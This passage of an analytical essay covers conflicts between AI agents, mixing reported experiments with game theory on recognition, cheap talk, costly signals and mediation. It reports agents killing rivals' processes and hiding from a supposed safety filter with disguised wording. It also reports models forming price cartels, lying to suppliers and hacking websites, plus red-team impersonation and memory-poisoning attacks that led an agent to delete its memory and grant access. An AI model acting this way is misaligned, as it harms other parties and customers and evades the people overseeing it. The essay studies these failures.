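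Anthropic concludes more broadly from the server experiment that a model's willingness to get along with others is separate from its other capabilities. It cites the Mythos models, which were good at both reaching truces and locking the others out. It adds that models better at carrying out tasks can take forceful actions more quickly.

The more capable models were better at ending conflicts. Mythos 5 ended almost every run in a truce, while the two older models mostly didn't. The more capable models looked worse early in the runs, since skill in running a server is also skill in taking it over. A handful of models from one company is not enough to show whether capability and restraint are unrelated in general, especially since the newer models differ from the older ones in training as well as ability. A safer conclusion is that a model can be very good at ending a conflict without being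 reluctant to start one.

### Rivals who can write to each other from the start

The agents on the server had to discover each other, but those in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, know from the start that they have competitors and can email them. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. It is told to outperform the others and maximise its profits relative to theirs. It is also told that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down.

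Agents have less room for agreement under these instructions than in the dispute over the server. An agent that cares only about its profit relative to others gains nothing from a deal that benefits everyone equally, although two agents could still gain at the expense of a third. Even so, agents in these simulations often made deals, many of them price cartels.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models. The company had previously seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceive others and seek power over them, but it found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also did worse as a business, both in the Arena, which has competitors, and in the version of the test without them.

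Much of the bad behaviour came back with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes one case in which the model planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier, so that the competitor would depend on it and it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. When it played against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

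Fable 5 may have colluded more than Opus 4.8 partly because it talked more. Anthropic notes that it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. But even after adjusting for the number of emails, its rate of collusion was more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

If some part of the training caused these differences, developers could remove it once they identified it. Comparing one released model with the next can't show whether it did, because the models differ in many ways at once, and Anthropic's discussion of the Andon Labs tests doesn't link the changes to any particular kind of training. A proper test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in the suspected training. Even the best result here, from Opus 4.8, was only a reduction in cartels.

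Fable 5 also knew it was in a simulation. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then went ahead and called it market stabilisation. At one point it reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were only part of the simulation. It still refused to commit insurance fraud, so knowing about the simulation didn't remove all its scruples. But that knowledge makes it harder to tell how the model would treat real competitors, and the server experiment has the same problem. An agent that suspects a test might fight harder because nobody will get hurt, or make peace because somebody is watching.

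Models from different companies also make and break deals. In a later simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices after learning they would compete. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

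Unlike the agents on the server, the vending agents looked for terms early. Perhaps they did so because they knew about each other and could talk, but the two situations differ in too many other ways to be sure. A vending agent can hurt a competitor mostly through prices and suppliers, while an agent on the server could remove its rival in one step. The vending agents' deals also came at the expense of customers, who had no say in them. Anthropic found the same problem in its own pricing experiment.

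### Fights over shared resources

Agents can also fight when their tasks are compatible. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real deployment inspired the server experiment, and its system card describes an incident of this kind. Several Mythos 5 agents were working on maths problems inside the company. A fault in the software that launched them started some of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests.

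Many of these agents killed the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being killed. Some gave their processes misleading names or launched decoys. Others wrote background scripts that killed duplicates. Nobody had told them to compete, and one agent solving its maths problem did not stop another from solving its own. They could have avoided the conflict by moving to separate directories and sharing the request limit.

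Anthropic calls such turf wars "very rare", and it found only this one when it monitored most of its internal traffic. But agents probably don't often end up in the same workspace by accident, so a count of incidents across all traffic doesn't measure how often they fight when they do. We would want to know that rate to judge the risk, and it will matter more as companies run more agents on the same systems.

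The monitoring may also miss things. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi objected to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice if its models behaved badly. He pointed out that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic only noticed when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

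Agents can do a lot of damage to each other without any hostility. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automated requests, at 30 per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. This flooding isn't a counter-action, because it isn't aimed at anyone, but an agent whose jobs keep failing may not be able to distinguish it from one.

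Some of the agents working on maths problems made the opposite mistake. When other agents killed their processes, they blamed a safety filter, which they thought had found forbidden keywords in their reasoning. They switched to what they called a "disguised vocabulary", which did not stop the attacks.

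## How can an agent recognise another party to a dispute?

An agent that loses its work on a shared machine sees a dead process or a changed file, but doesn't see the rival that caused it. The agents at Anthropic that blamed a safety filter could not have negotiated because they didn't know another party was involved.

### What each side has to know

Two agents recognise each other as parties to a dispute when each believes the other is an agent with its own aim, knows the other believes the same of it, and knows where to send the other a message.

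An agent can easily overlook what the other side believes. Suppose the Rust agent has worked out that a Go agent keeps replacing its program, but the Go agent still thinks a faulty script is undoing its deployments. The Go agent will keep redeploying, as it would after any fault. The Rust agent may take this as a refusal to compromise, although the Go agent does not know that anyone wants one.

A note in the repository solves the problem only if the Go agent reads it, and the Rust agent can't be sure of that until it gets a reply. The Rust agent should therefore ask for a one-line acknowledgement before proposing any terms.

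### Who replaced the program?

Suppose an agent has rewritten a program in Rust, then finds that a working Go version has replaced it. The agent considers three explanations: a fault, another agent with its own task, or an attacker trying to do damage. Before examining the Go version, it thought a fault was most likely. But a fault would almost never produce a working program in another language, and an attacker would usually have simpler ways to cause harm.

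The agent combines these judgements using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by the chance that the explanation would produce this evidence, then divides each result by the sum of these products (0.25).

| Explanation | Prior belief | Chance of this evidence | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Agent with its own task | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 96% |
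| Attacker | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2% |

The agent can now be fairly sure that it has a rival with its own task. It would have learned much less from an empty directory. If the three explanations would produce an empty directory with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, a fault is still the best guess, at about 63%, and the chance of a rival with its own task falls to about 17%. So it is worth checking what replaced the work before reacting to the loss.

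The result also depends on the agent's prior. If the agent had initially given a rival with its own task a probability of only 1%, and added the difference to the probability of a fault, it would end up at 30% for a rival instead of 96%. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes measuring what agents assume about unknown counterparts. It adds that these assumptions may strongly affect how easily others can exploit an agent, so always assuming the best is not a safe default either.

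### Sabotage that produces its own evidence

Suppose the Rust agent kills the Go process anyway and soon afterwards finds its account locked. An attacker would lock the account 90% of the time. An agent with its own task would do so only 5% of the time if the Rust agent had left it alone, but 60% of the time if the Rust agent had just killed its process. For simplicity, this example assumes that faults never lock accounts.

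The Rust agent should use the 60% figure because it attacked first. If it forgets that it attacked first and uses the 5% figure, it will soon be convinced that it faces an attacker.

| Belief that the other is an attacker | Before any lockout | After one lockout | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent allows for its own sabotage | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Agent ignores its own sabotage | 2% | 27% | 87% |

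The Go agent can make the same mistake about the Rust agent, and each will then see its own attacks as self-defence. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described a similar process between states, the spiral model. Each government knows that its own intentions are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response, the government sees no innocent reason for it and concludes that the rival is hostile. Accidental escalation can also start a spiral, because the other side sees the act but doesn't know it was a mistake. Kenneth Payne included such accidents in his simulated nuclear crises between language models.

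Jervis contrasted spirals of mutual fear with conflicts in which one side really is an aggressor. People who worry about spirals tend to think of 1914, while those who worry about aggressors think of the 1930s. A concession can calm a frightened rival, but an aggressor will take it as a sign of weakness and demand more. Threats may stop an aggressor, but they confirm a frightened rival's fears. Neither firmness nor conciliation is always right, so a government has to judge which kind of rival it faces.

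The same is true on the server. Suppose the Rust agent considers restoring the Go process and stopping its sabotage. If its rival is only defending itself, this ends the fight and the Rust agent gains 5. If its rival is an attacker, the pause gives the rival time to take over the machine and the Rust agent loses 20. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival is an attacker is below 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. After one lockout, an agent that allows for its own sabotage puts that chance at 3%, well below the threshold. An agent that ignores its own sabotage puts it at 27%, so it keeps fighting a rival that would probably have stopped.

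Pausing also makes the rival's next move more informative, and an agent that never pauses may never find out whether its rival is an attacker or an agent with its own task. While the sabotage continues, a lockout is only 1.5 times as likely from an attacker as from an agent with its own task (0.9 against 0.6). If the Rust agent stops and its rival notices, a further lockout is 18 times as likely from an attacker (0.9 against 0.05).

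### Did the Wikipedia bots fight?

Programs were undoing each other's work long before language models existed. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) covers simple bots that did jobs such as fixing links on 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, each bot reversed other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the ten years, while human editors reversed each other's an average of 3 times. Some pairs of bots went on reversing each other's edits for years.

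Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated this analysis in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and rejected its main conclusion. They read the cases in context, sorted them using the short comments that bots leave with their edits, and found that the great majority were routine and often collaborative work. For example, if editors rename an article and later change the name back, the bots that update links to it will reverse earlier edits without any disagreement. Such cases can look like conflict without recognition because each bot applied its own rules without detecting that another bot was on the other side.

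Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger argument, because a count of reversals can't distinguish a quarrel from maintenance. Some bots did conflict, but counting reversals greatly overstates how much. An agent that finds its file changed must also tell conflict from maintenance, with much less information. If most changes on its machine are routine, it should start by assuming that hostility is unlikely, and a comment explaining each change would help it more than a record that only shows the change happened.

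Unlike on Anthropic's server, bots on Wikipedia normally ran under their own accounts, with a known operator and a page for complaints. The bots could not recognise a conflict, but a person who noticed one knew whom to ask.

### Names, records and somewhere to write

On a shared server, an agent needs to find out which agent made a change, who authorised that agent, and where to reach it. If three agents use one administrator account, the log will show the same name for all of them, so each needs its own identifier and a record linking it to its principal. The agents should be able to read the log but not alter it. They also need a shared message channel and the name of a person to contact if they can't agree.

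Standards for how AI agents identify each other are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on them in February 2026. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary standards, open protocols, and research on identity and authentication for agents that deal with each other. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, asked the public how an agent could prove its authority and convey the intent of its actions, and how to make its logs tamper-proof.

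Booth and colleagues planned to start with agents inside organisations and postponed the case of external agents from untrusted sources. Recognition is hardest in that postponed case, where the agents are strangers. Inside one company, an administrator can often find out who launched a rival agent.

In October 2026, NIST published ten principles for agent identity systems. Under these principles, people should be able to trace every agent to whoever launched it, and the agent should leave a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, according to NIST, current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten. A practical guide is still to come. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, as saying that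 standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when this kind of work starts.

Message protocols are more developed. Google released one, Agent2Agent, in 2025. An agent that uses it can publish a card with its name, provider, skills and an address for requests. The protocol is mainly meant to help agents find others to work with, so a card describes what an agent can do, not what it is doing on a particular server. The Rust agent would still need to know which card belonged to the agent that replaced its program. It could find this in a log that recorded the card's address with every change.

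### How well do agents judge identity?

Good records are useful only if agents check them properly. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave twenty researchers two weeks to interact with language-model agents and try to break them. The six agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and wide control over their own machines. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often failures occurred. They also gave outsiders more access than the agent software's security advice recommends.

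Several researchers failed to impersonate Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash, before one succeeded. This researcher first changed their Discord display name to match Chris's, but Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number was different and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access.

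In a dispute, an opponent could use it to pose as an agent's principal and order the agent to stand down. The agent would think its principal had settled the matter.

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, were more suspicious but no better at checking identities. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email, and asked the person using the Discord account to confirm that they were the owner. An impostor would have confirmed this too. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on the same account.

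An agent can even fail to recognise itself. One agent, Flux, read its own earlier messages in a shared channel and concluded that a second copy of Flux had sent them. It began to publish its source code so that the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in, and Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion.

Shapira and colleagues think such failures happened because the agents had no reliable model of whom they served, whom they were merely talking to and what they owed to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. Such an agent could negotiate poorly even if it knew exactly who the other party was, because it might give up its principal's interests to a persistent opponent.

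A shared channel helped in one case. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both posted summaries in a joint channel, Doug saw the difference and warned Mira, who explained its reasoning and agreed to be more careful. The agents shared an owner and had no conflicting aims, so this was easier than settling a dispute. The researchers found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

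### Fakes, copies and targets

These failures support the objection that identity is unreliable because agents can fake it. Cryptographic credentials make a false name much harder to use than it was on Discord, but someone can still steal a credential or manipulate the agent that holds it. Shapira and colleagues argue that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from other text they read, so an outsider's words can redirect a properly identified agent. A valid credential also does not show what an agent is trying to do.

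However, agents don't always need a name to start negotiating. The Rust agent could ask whoever answers its note to make the Go program display a random word. Only someone who controls the program could do this, and the Rust agent needs to reach whoever has that control. The test would not show that this party has authority to agree to terms or will keep them.

A second worry is that people can copy an agent or give it new instructions, so a reputation earned under one name predicts little about what the agent will do next. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) suggests giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to a digital signature of its current code and model, and checking that identity before every critical operation. A modified agent could then no longer use the reputation it earned before the change. But an honest agent would also lose its record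 whenever its developer updated it, unless others could link the two versions.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its code and model stay the same. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to store in its memory a link to rules that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added instructions to get other agents to shut down, which Ash tried to follow. A signature covering only Ash's code and model would not have changed.

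It may be better to attach reputation to the person or organisation behind the agent. NIST recommends that agents have their own identifiers, tied to the user or system that operates them. A company usually outlasts any version of its agents, and others can complain to it or stop dealing with it. This works less well against an operator that can easily register under a new name.

An agent that announces itself may also become a target. Ash posted on Moltbook, a social network for agents, about its handling of a secret that a researcher had asked it to delete. The next day, the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Ash's openness gave it a bad reputation it didn't deserve, since the secret was a made-up password and the researcher who supplied it had approved the deletion.

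Agents could identify themselves while revealing less. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it. An agent might prove that a registered company had authorised it without naming the company. It could also describe its task and give a contact address while withholding its access rights and any weaknesses it had found. If a rival could lock it out in a single step, even those details might be too much to reveal, and it would be safer to write to the server's administrator first.

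## When can a message prevent an attack?

Once two agents have identified each other, they will probably exchange only *cheap talk* at first, which means messages that take no resources to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Such messages did not reduce the risk of a fight in Fearon's bargaining model, but in other situations they can prevent an attack that would otherwise be certain.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that a message that uses no resources to send still has consequences if the listener acts on it. A misinformed listener will make mistakes, and if those mistakes also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest. How much such a message can achieve therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap.

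### How much can a free message tell?

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the sender knows a number m, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses an action y and loses (y − m)², so it wants y to equal m. The sender loses (y − m − b)², so it wants y to equal m + b, where b is called the bias.

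Suppose the Go agent decides how much of a server's computing time to leave for the Rust agent. It wants to leave exactly what the Rust agent needs, but the Rust agent wants five percentage points more, so b, the difference between their preferences, is 0.05. The Go agent cannot trust an exact figure from the Rust agent. If it did, a Rust agent that needed 40% would ask for 45%, and if the Go agent routinely subtracted five points, the Rust agent would add ten. The Go agent can still believe a vaguer message if the Rust agent chooses among three, each covering a range of needs.

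| What the Rust agent needs | What it says | What the Go agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0–13% | "A little" | 7% |
| 13–47% | "Some" | 30% |
| 47–100% | "A lot" | 73% |

A Rust agent that needs 10% would most like to get 15%. It gets 7% if it tells the truth and 30% if it exaggerates. Because 7% is closer to 15%, it tells the truth. Compared with silence, these three messages reduce the Go agent's average squared error by about four-fifths, and both agents are better off.

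In general, at most N distinct messages can carry information, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the limit is three. With b = 0.1, the limit is two. When b is 0.25 or more, N is 1, so the sender sends the same message whatever it knows, and the receiver learns nothing.

Even when two sides' interests overlap, they may not communicate. There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to send a meaningful one. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is implausible when the two share a language and the sender has no reason to lie. People normally start from the literal meaning of a statement, then ask why the sender would want them to believe it.

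### Is "I will not attack" credible?

An agent that hears this promise can ask two questions, which Farrell and Rabin use to judge statements about intentions. If the speaker expects the listener to believe the promise, does the speaker have a reason to keep it? Would the speaker want the listener to believe the promise only if it were true? The answers differ across the three games introduced earlier.

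In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate isn't credible, because the speaker gains by breaking it and wants the other side to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do. People in experiments with moderate stakes cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. According to Farrell and Rabin, they behave as if they would rather cooperate when the other person does, which makes the game a stag hunt for them.

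In the **stag hunt**, a speaker that promises to hold back has a good reason to keep its promise if it expects the listener to believe it, because it then gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by attacking. But Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the listener still learns nothing from the promise. A speaker that has decided to attack will make the same promise, because it gets 2 if the listener holds back and only 1 if the listener attacks too.

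Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force, but suspect that talk would still do much to bring about mutual restraint. They don't prove this, but they note that talk can change a speaker's incentives as well as reveal its plans. An agent in a stag hunt would attack only because it doubts that the other will hold back. If it says it will hold back before deciding what to do, and expects the listener to believe it, holding back becomes its best choice.

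Aumann's objection is therefore stronger when the speaker has already acted. An agent that has launched a kill script gains from denying it, whereas an agent that is still deciding may be persuaded by the exchange. Schlag and Vida (2015) separately model messages about future plans and messages about past actions. This difference gives agents on a server a reason to talk before any of them has deployed anything.

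In **Chicken**, a promise to hold back is believable but unattractive. A speaker that meant to attack would not want the listener to expect restraint, because the listener would then attack and both would get −10. But a speaker that makes the promise honestly is giving in, and gets −1. Both sides would rather say "I will attack", and if both say it, neither learns which will give way. Farrell and Rabin describe a laboratory experiment with a somewhat similar game, in which people coordinated much less well when both could send messages than when only one could.

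Aumann and Hart (2003) show in *Long Cheap Talk* that an extended exchange can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. In Chicken, the two agents could use their messages to draw lots. Each names "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they match, the first agent gives way, and if they differ, the second does. Each then gets 0 on average, compared with −0.1 in the equilibrium where both choose at random. The loser has no reason to break the agreement, because it gets −1 by giving way and would get −10 in a collision.

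### How talk can stop an arms race

So far, both sides have known which game they are playing. But an agent that believes it is in a stag hunt may worry that its rival would rather attack no matter what the agent itself does. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even a small worry of this kind can lead both sides to attack, and that cheap talk can make this less likely.

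In the model, two players decide at the same time whether to arm. On the server, arming could mean installing a script that can kill the other agent's processes. If neither arms, both get 0. A player that stays unarmed while the other arms loses d. Arming lowers a player's payoff by c, but raises it by μ if the other stays unarmed. Each player knows only its own c, which is independent of the other's and always below d. A player with c below μ prefers to arm whatever the other does. Any other player would rather neither armed, but prefers to arm if the other does.

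For example, suppose d is 10, μ is 0.4, and each player's cost c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Only 5% of players always prefer to arm. But a player with a 5% chance of meeting an armed opponent should arm if its cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88, which is true of 11% of players. The chance of meeting an armed opponent is then at least 11%, so players with slightly higher costs should arm too. Repeating this reasoning raises the share of players that arm from 11% to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%.

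An arms race is therefore certain, although in 90% of meetings neither player is the kind that always wants to arm. When costs are spread evenly like this, an arms race is certain as long as any players of that kind exist, however rare they are. More generally, it is certain if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of players with costs below c. If players with low costs are scarce enough, this condition fails and the chain can stop before it reaches everyone.

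Now suppose that each player can first say "dove" or "hawk". Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which players don't all say whatever sounds most peaceful, even though everyone wants the other side to stay unarmed. This equilibrium divides the players into three groups by their cost of arming.

| Cost of arming | What the player says | When it arms |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest ("very tough") | "Dove" | Always |
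| Slightly higher ("fairly tough") | "Hawk" | Only if the other says "dove" |
| Highest ("normal") | "Dove" | Only if the other says "hawk" |

The most dangerous players say "dove" because most opponents are normal, and a normal opponent stays unarmed only if it hears "dove". Normal players say "dove" because saying "hawk" would start an arms race with every other normal player.

The fairly tough players care most about knowing what the other side will do. If one of them said "dove" and stayed unarmed, it would risk meeting a very tough opponent, and for this player the downside of arming is too small to justify that risk. If it said "dove" and armed, it would be arming against everyone. If it says "hawk", it can match its opponent, because two hawks both stay unarmed and a hawk and a dove both arm.

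Without messages, players with moderate costs arm because they fear players with slightly lower costs, who fear others with lower costs still. The fairly tough players break this chain of fear when they identify themselves. After two "dove" messages, a normal player knows that its opponent is either another normal player or one of the very tough. If the very tough are rare enough, staying unarmed is worth the risk.

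Solving the model's equations for the example above gives 19% very tough, 17% fairly tough and 64% normal players. Neither side arms in 44% of meetings, compared with 0% when they can't talk. If μ falls to 0.01, so that only one player in 800 always prefers to arm, neither side arms in 85% of meetings. The chance that anyone arms approaches zero as μ approaches zero.

In 24% of meetings in the first case and 11% in the second, however, a very tough player says "dove" and then arms against a normal player that hasn't armed. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk alone can't prevent this, because a player that always wants to arm has no reason to admit it. They compare such players to Hitler, who in 1935 signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's with no intention of keeping it.

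The model also has less peaceful equilibria, including one in which players ignore the messages and all arm. It doesn't explain how two strangers would know which equilibrium they are in. If striking first brings a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, where talk doesn't help. Agents that can lock each other out in one step may face such a game.

In the model, it may also be enough for one player to reveal its preferences, because the chain of fear cannot start once both players know them. If a player is normal and its rival knows this, the rival has no reason to fear it. The player can then expect the rival to stay unarmed, unless the rival is one of the rare players that always arm.

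### Paying to be believed

Even a threat that is easy to make may harm the state that makes it once the other side responds. In Trager (2010), *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a state that feels threatened can back down, stand firm, build weapons, find new allies or strike first. An empty threat may provoke any of the last three without gaining anything for the state that made it, so a state's statements can change what others believe about its intentions.

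A *costly signal* is an act that is informative because it has a drawback that a sender of another type would not accept. In a 1997 article, Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to show resolve: sinking costs and tying hands.

A sunk cost is a loss that the sender bears whatever happens next. Suppose that keeping the Rust version is worth 10 to a determined agent and 4 to a half-hearted one, and that the Go agent will give way if convinced that its rival is determined. If the Rust agent visibly wastes computing time worth 5, the Go agent can conclude that its rival is determined, because a half-hearted agent would lose 1 even if the bluff worked. Any waste worth between 4 and 10 would distinguish the two types, but a determined agent bears this loss even if the Go agent would have given way without the signal.

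A leader who ties their hands creates a penalty that they face only if they later back down. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally will look weak to voters if they then do nothing. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war, because tying their hands makes it harder to back down when challenged.

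Real signals often combine the two. Slantchev (2004) points out that a state pays for mobilising its army whether or not war follows, but mobilising also makes it more likely to win. An agent that rents extra processors to show how much it cares would also become more dangerous, and its rival might reasonably treat the signal as preparation for an attack.

An agent that might attack out of fear needs evidence that its rival has good intentions, rather than evidence of the rival's resolve. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state can provide this evidence by taking a risk that an aggressor would avoid. Suppose the Rust agent can permanently give up its power to lock the Go agent out. If it never planned to use this power, it loses only some protection, worth 1. If it is an aggressor, it loses its plan of attack, worth 5. If being trusted is worth 3 to either type, a peaceful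 agent gains 2 overall by giving up the power and an aggressor loses 2. Only a peaceful agent would give it up, so the Go agent can trust a Rust agent that does.

The gesture can be too small or too large. If the Rust agent gave up something that an aggressor would value at only 2, an aggressor would give it up too. If the lost protection were worth more than 3, even a peaceful agent would refuse. The best gesture gives up something that a peaceful agent values little and an aggressor values highly, and the two agents may have to work up to it in small steps.

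### Which costly signals could AI agents send?

Wasting compute to show resolve proves little if the agent doesn't care about the bill. A state that mobilises its army has less money for other things, but an agent may be spending its principal's money without any instruction to save it. A less determined agent would then spend as readily as a determined one. Budgets also differ, so an expensive signal may only show that the agent has a rich principal. The signal works better if the agent gives up something it needs for its own task, such as part of a fixed allowance of computing time.

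**Disarming** is hard because software is easy to copy. An agent that deletes its kill script may have another copy or be able to write a new one within a minute, so even an aggressor would be willing to delete its script. Giving up an access right that only an administrator can restore is a much better signal. The rival would still have to check that the right was gone, and whether agents can prove this to each other is a separate problem.

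**Tying hands** requires the sender to have something to lose by breaking its word. An agent that will shut down when its task ends may not care about its reputation afterwards, although the company that operates it may. Voters may punish a leader for backing down from a threat, but an agent's principal would often be relieved if the agent backed down. The same principal might be angry if the agent promised to leave a rival's work alone and then destroyed it. If so, an agent could use its principal as an audience to make its promises of restraint more believable, but not its threats. This works only if the principal reads the messages and cares about broken promises to outsiders.

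Unlike states, copies of one model may be able to avoid the chain of fear without sending any signals. Baliga and Sjöström assume that neither side can infer the other's cost of arming from its own, but two agents can do this if both know that they are identical copies with equivalent tasks. However, an agent with access to a copy of its rival could test thousands of messages on that copy and send the rival the most persuasive one. A rival that suspects this should give less weight to how convincing a message sounds.

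**Honesty** might be the most useful difference. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theories assume either that people can lie without penalty or that they can withhold information but cannot lie. Speakers who can lie but dislike doing it fall between these two cases. Suppose that breaking a promise lowers an agent's payoff by more than 1, in the units of the Prisoner's Dilemma table. An agent that has promised to hold back then does better by keeping its promise, whatever the other agent does, because attacking gains it only 1. If both agents are like this and both make the promise, neither attacks.

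People seem to have some aversion to lying. In an experiment that Farrell and Rabin cite, people who could talk while they bargained achieved more of the possible gains than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows for purely self-interested bargainers. Farrell and Rabin suspect that some of them told the truth even when lying would have benefited them.

Developers could try to train the same aversion into agents, but it would have to cover dealings with rivals as well as users. Anthropic's agents were not reliably honest with rivals. They disguised their programs and planted code in each other's names. An honest agent also gains little unless others can tell that it is honest, and a dishonest agent will claim to be honest too.

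### What a mediator can do by keeping secrets

When direct talk can't settle a dispute, it sometimes helps if each side talks privately to a mediator. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator that has no money, inside information or power to enforce anything. Its only advantage is that it can decide how much of what it hears to pass on.

Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 1. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the agent knows which it is. A fight destroys 30% of the prize. A strong agent takes the remaining 0.7 from a weak one, and two equally strong agents get 0.35 each on average. A strong agent therefore expects 0.525 from fighting an unknown opponent, so it will refuse an equal split, which would give it only 0.5.

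Each agent privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. The best mediator then follows a rule that both agents know in advance.

| What the agents report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70/30 in favour of the strong agent with probability 5/8, and otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split half the time, and otherwise walks away, so they fight |

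When a strong agent receives a proposal for an equal split, it can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. If it knew that the opponent was weak, it would fight, because that fight would be worth 0.7. But a fight against a strong opponent is worth only 0.35, and under this rule the chance that the opponent is weak is only 3/7. On average, a fight is therefore worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the equal split, so the strong agent has no reason to refuse.

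A weak agent has no reason to lie to the mediator either. If it claims to be strong, it gets a better deal against a weak opponent, but against a strong one the mediator may withdraw, leaving it to fight and get nothing. On average it gets 0.4375 whether it lies or tells the truth.

If both agents report honestly and accept every proposal, they avoid a fight 87.5% of the time. If they told each other the truth directly, they could avoid one at most 80% of the time. A strong agent that knew its opponent was weak would always insist on 0.7, so weak agents would be more tempted to pretend to be strong. Pairs in which both agents claimed to be strong would then have to fight more often to deter weak agents from lying.

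Hörner and colleagues prove that this mediator prevents as many fights as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding. But the mediator must be willing to walk away, even when it could still propose a deal that both sides would accept. If weak agents knew that it would always keep trying, they would risk less by bluffing. The benefit also depends on what the agents are hiding. Fey and Ramsay found that private mediation had no advantage over direct talk in disputes where the agents were unsure only about each other's costs of fighting.

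Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory on 144 people, mostly students, who played for money. The researchers ran one version with the numbers in the example above and another in which only a third of players were strong. Players sent messages directly to each other in one part of the experiment and to a computer in another. The computer followed the best rule for the version being played, and the experimenters displayed that rule on a screen throughout.

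Players were much more honest with the computer mediator than with each other. When half of the players were strong, weak players admitted weakness in 31% of their messages in direct talk and 57% under mediation. When a third were strong, the figures were 30% and 64%. However, mediation did not make peace more frequent in either version.

Casella and colleagues think this is partly because the most peaceful equilibrium is fragile. Suppose one in ten weak players claims to be strong. When a strong player is offered an equal split, its opponent is now slightly more likely to be weak, so the value of fighting rises from 0.500 to 0.503. The strong player should therefore refuse, even though refusing gains it almost nothing and destroys 30% of the prize. In the experiment, people's departures from the theory likewise reduced their own payoffs only slightly but caused many more fights.

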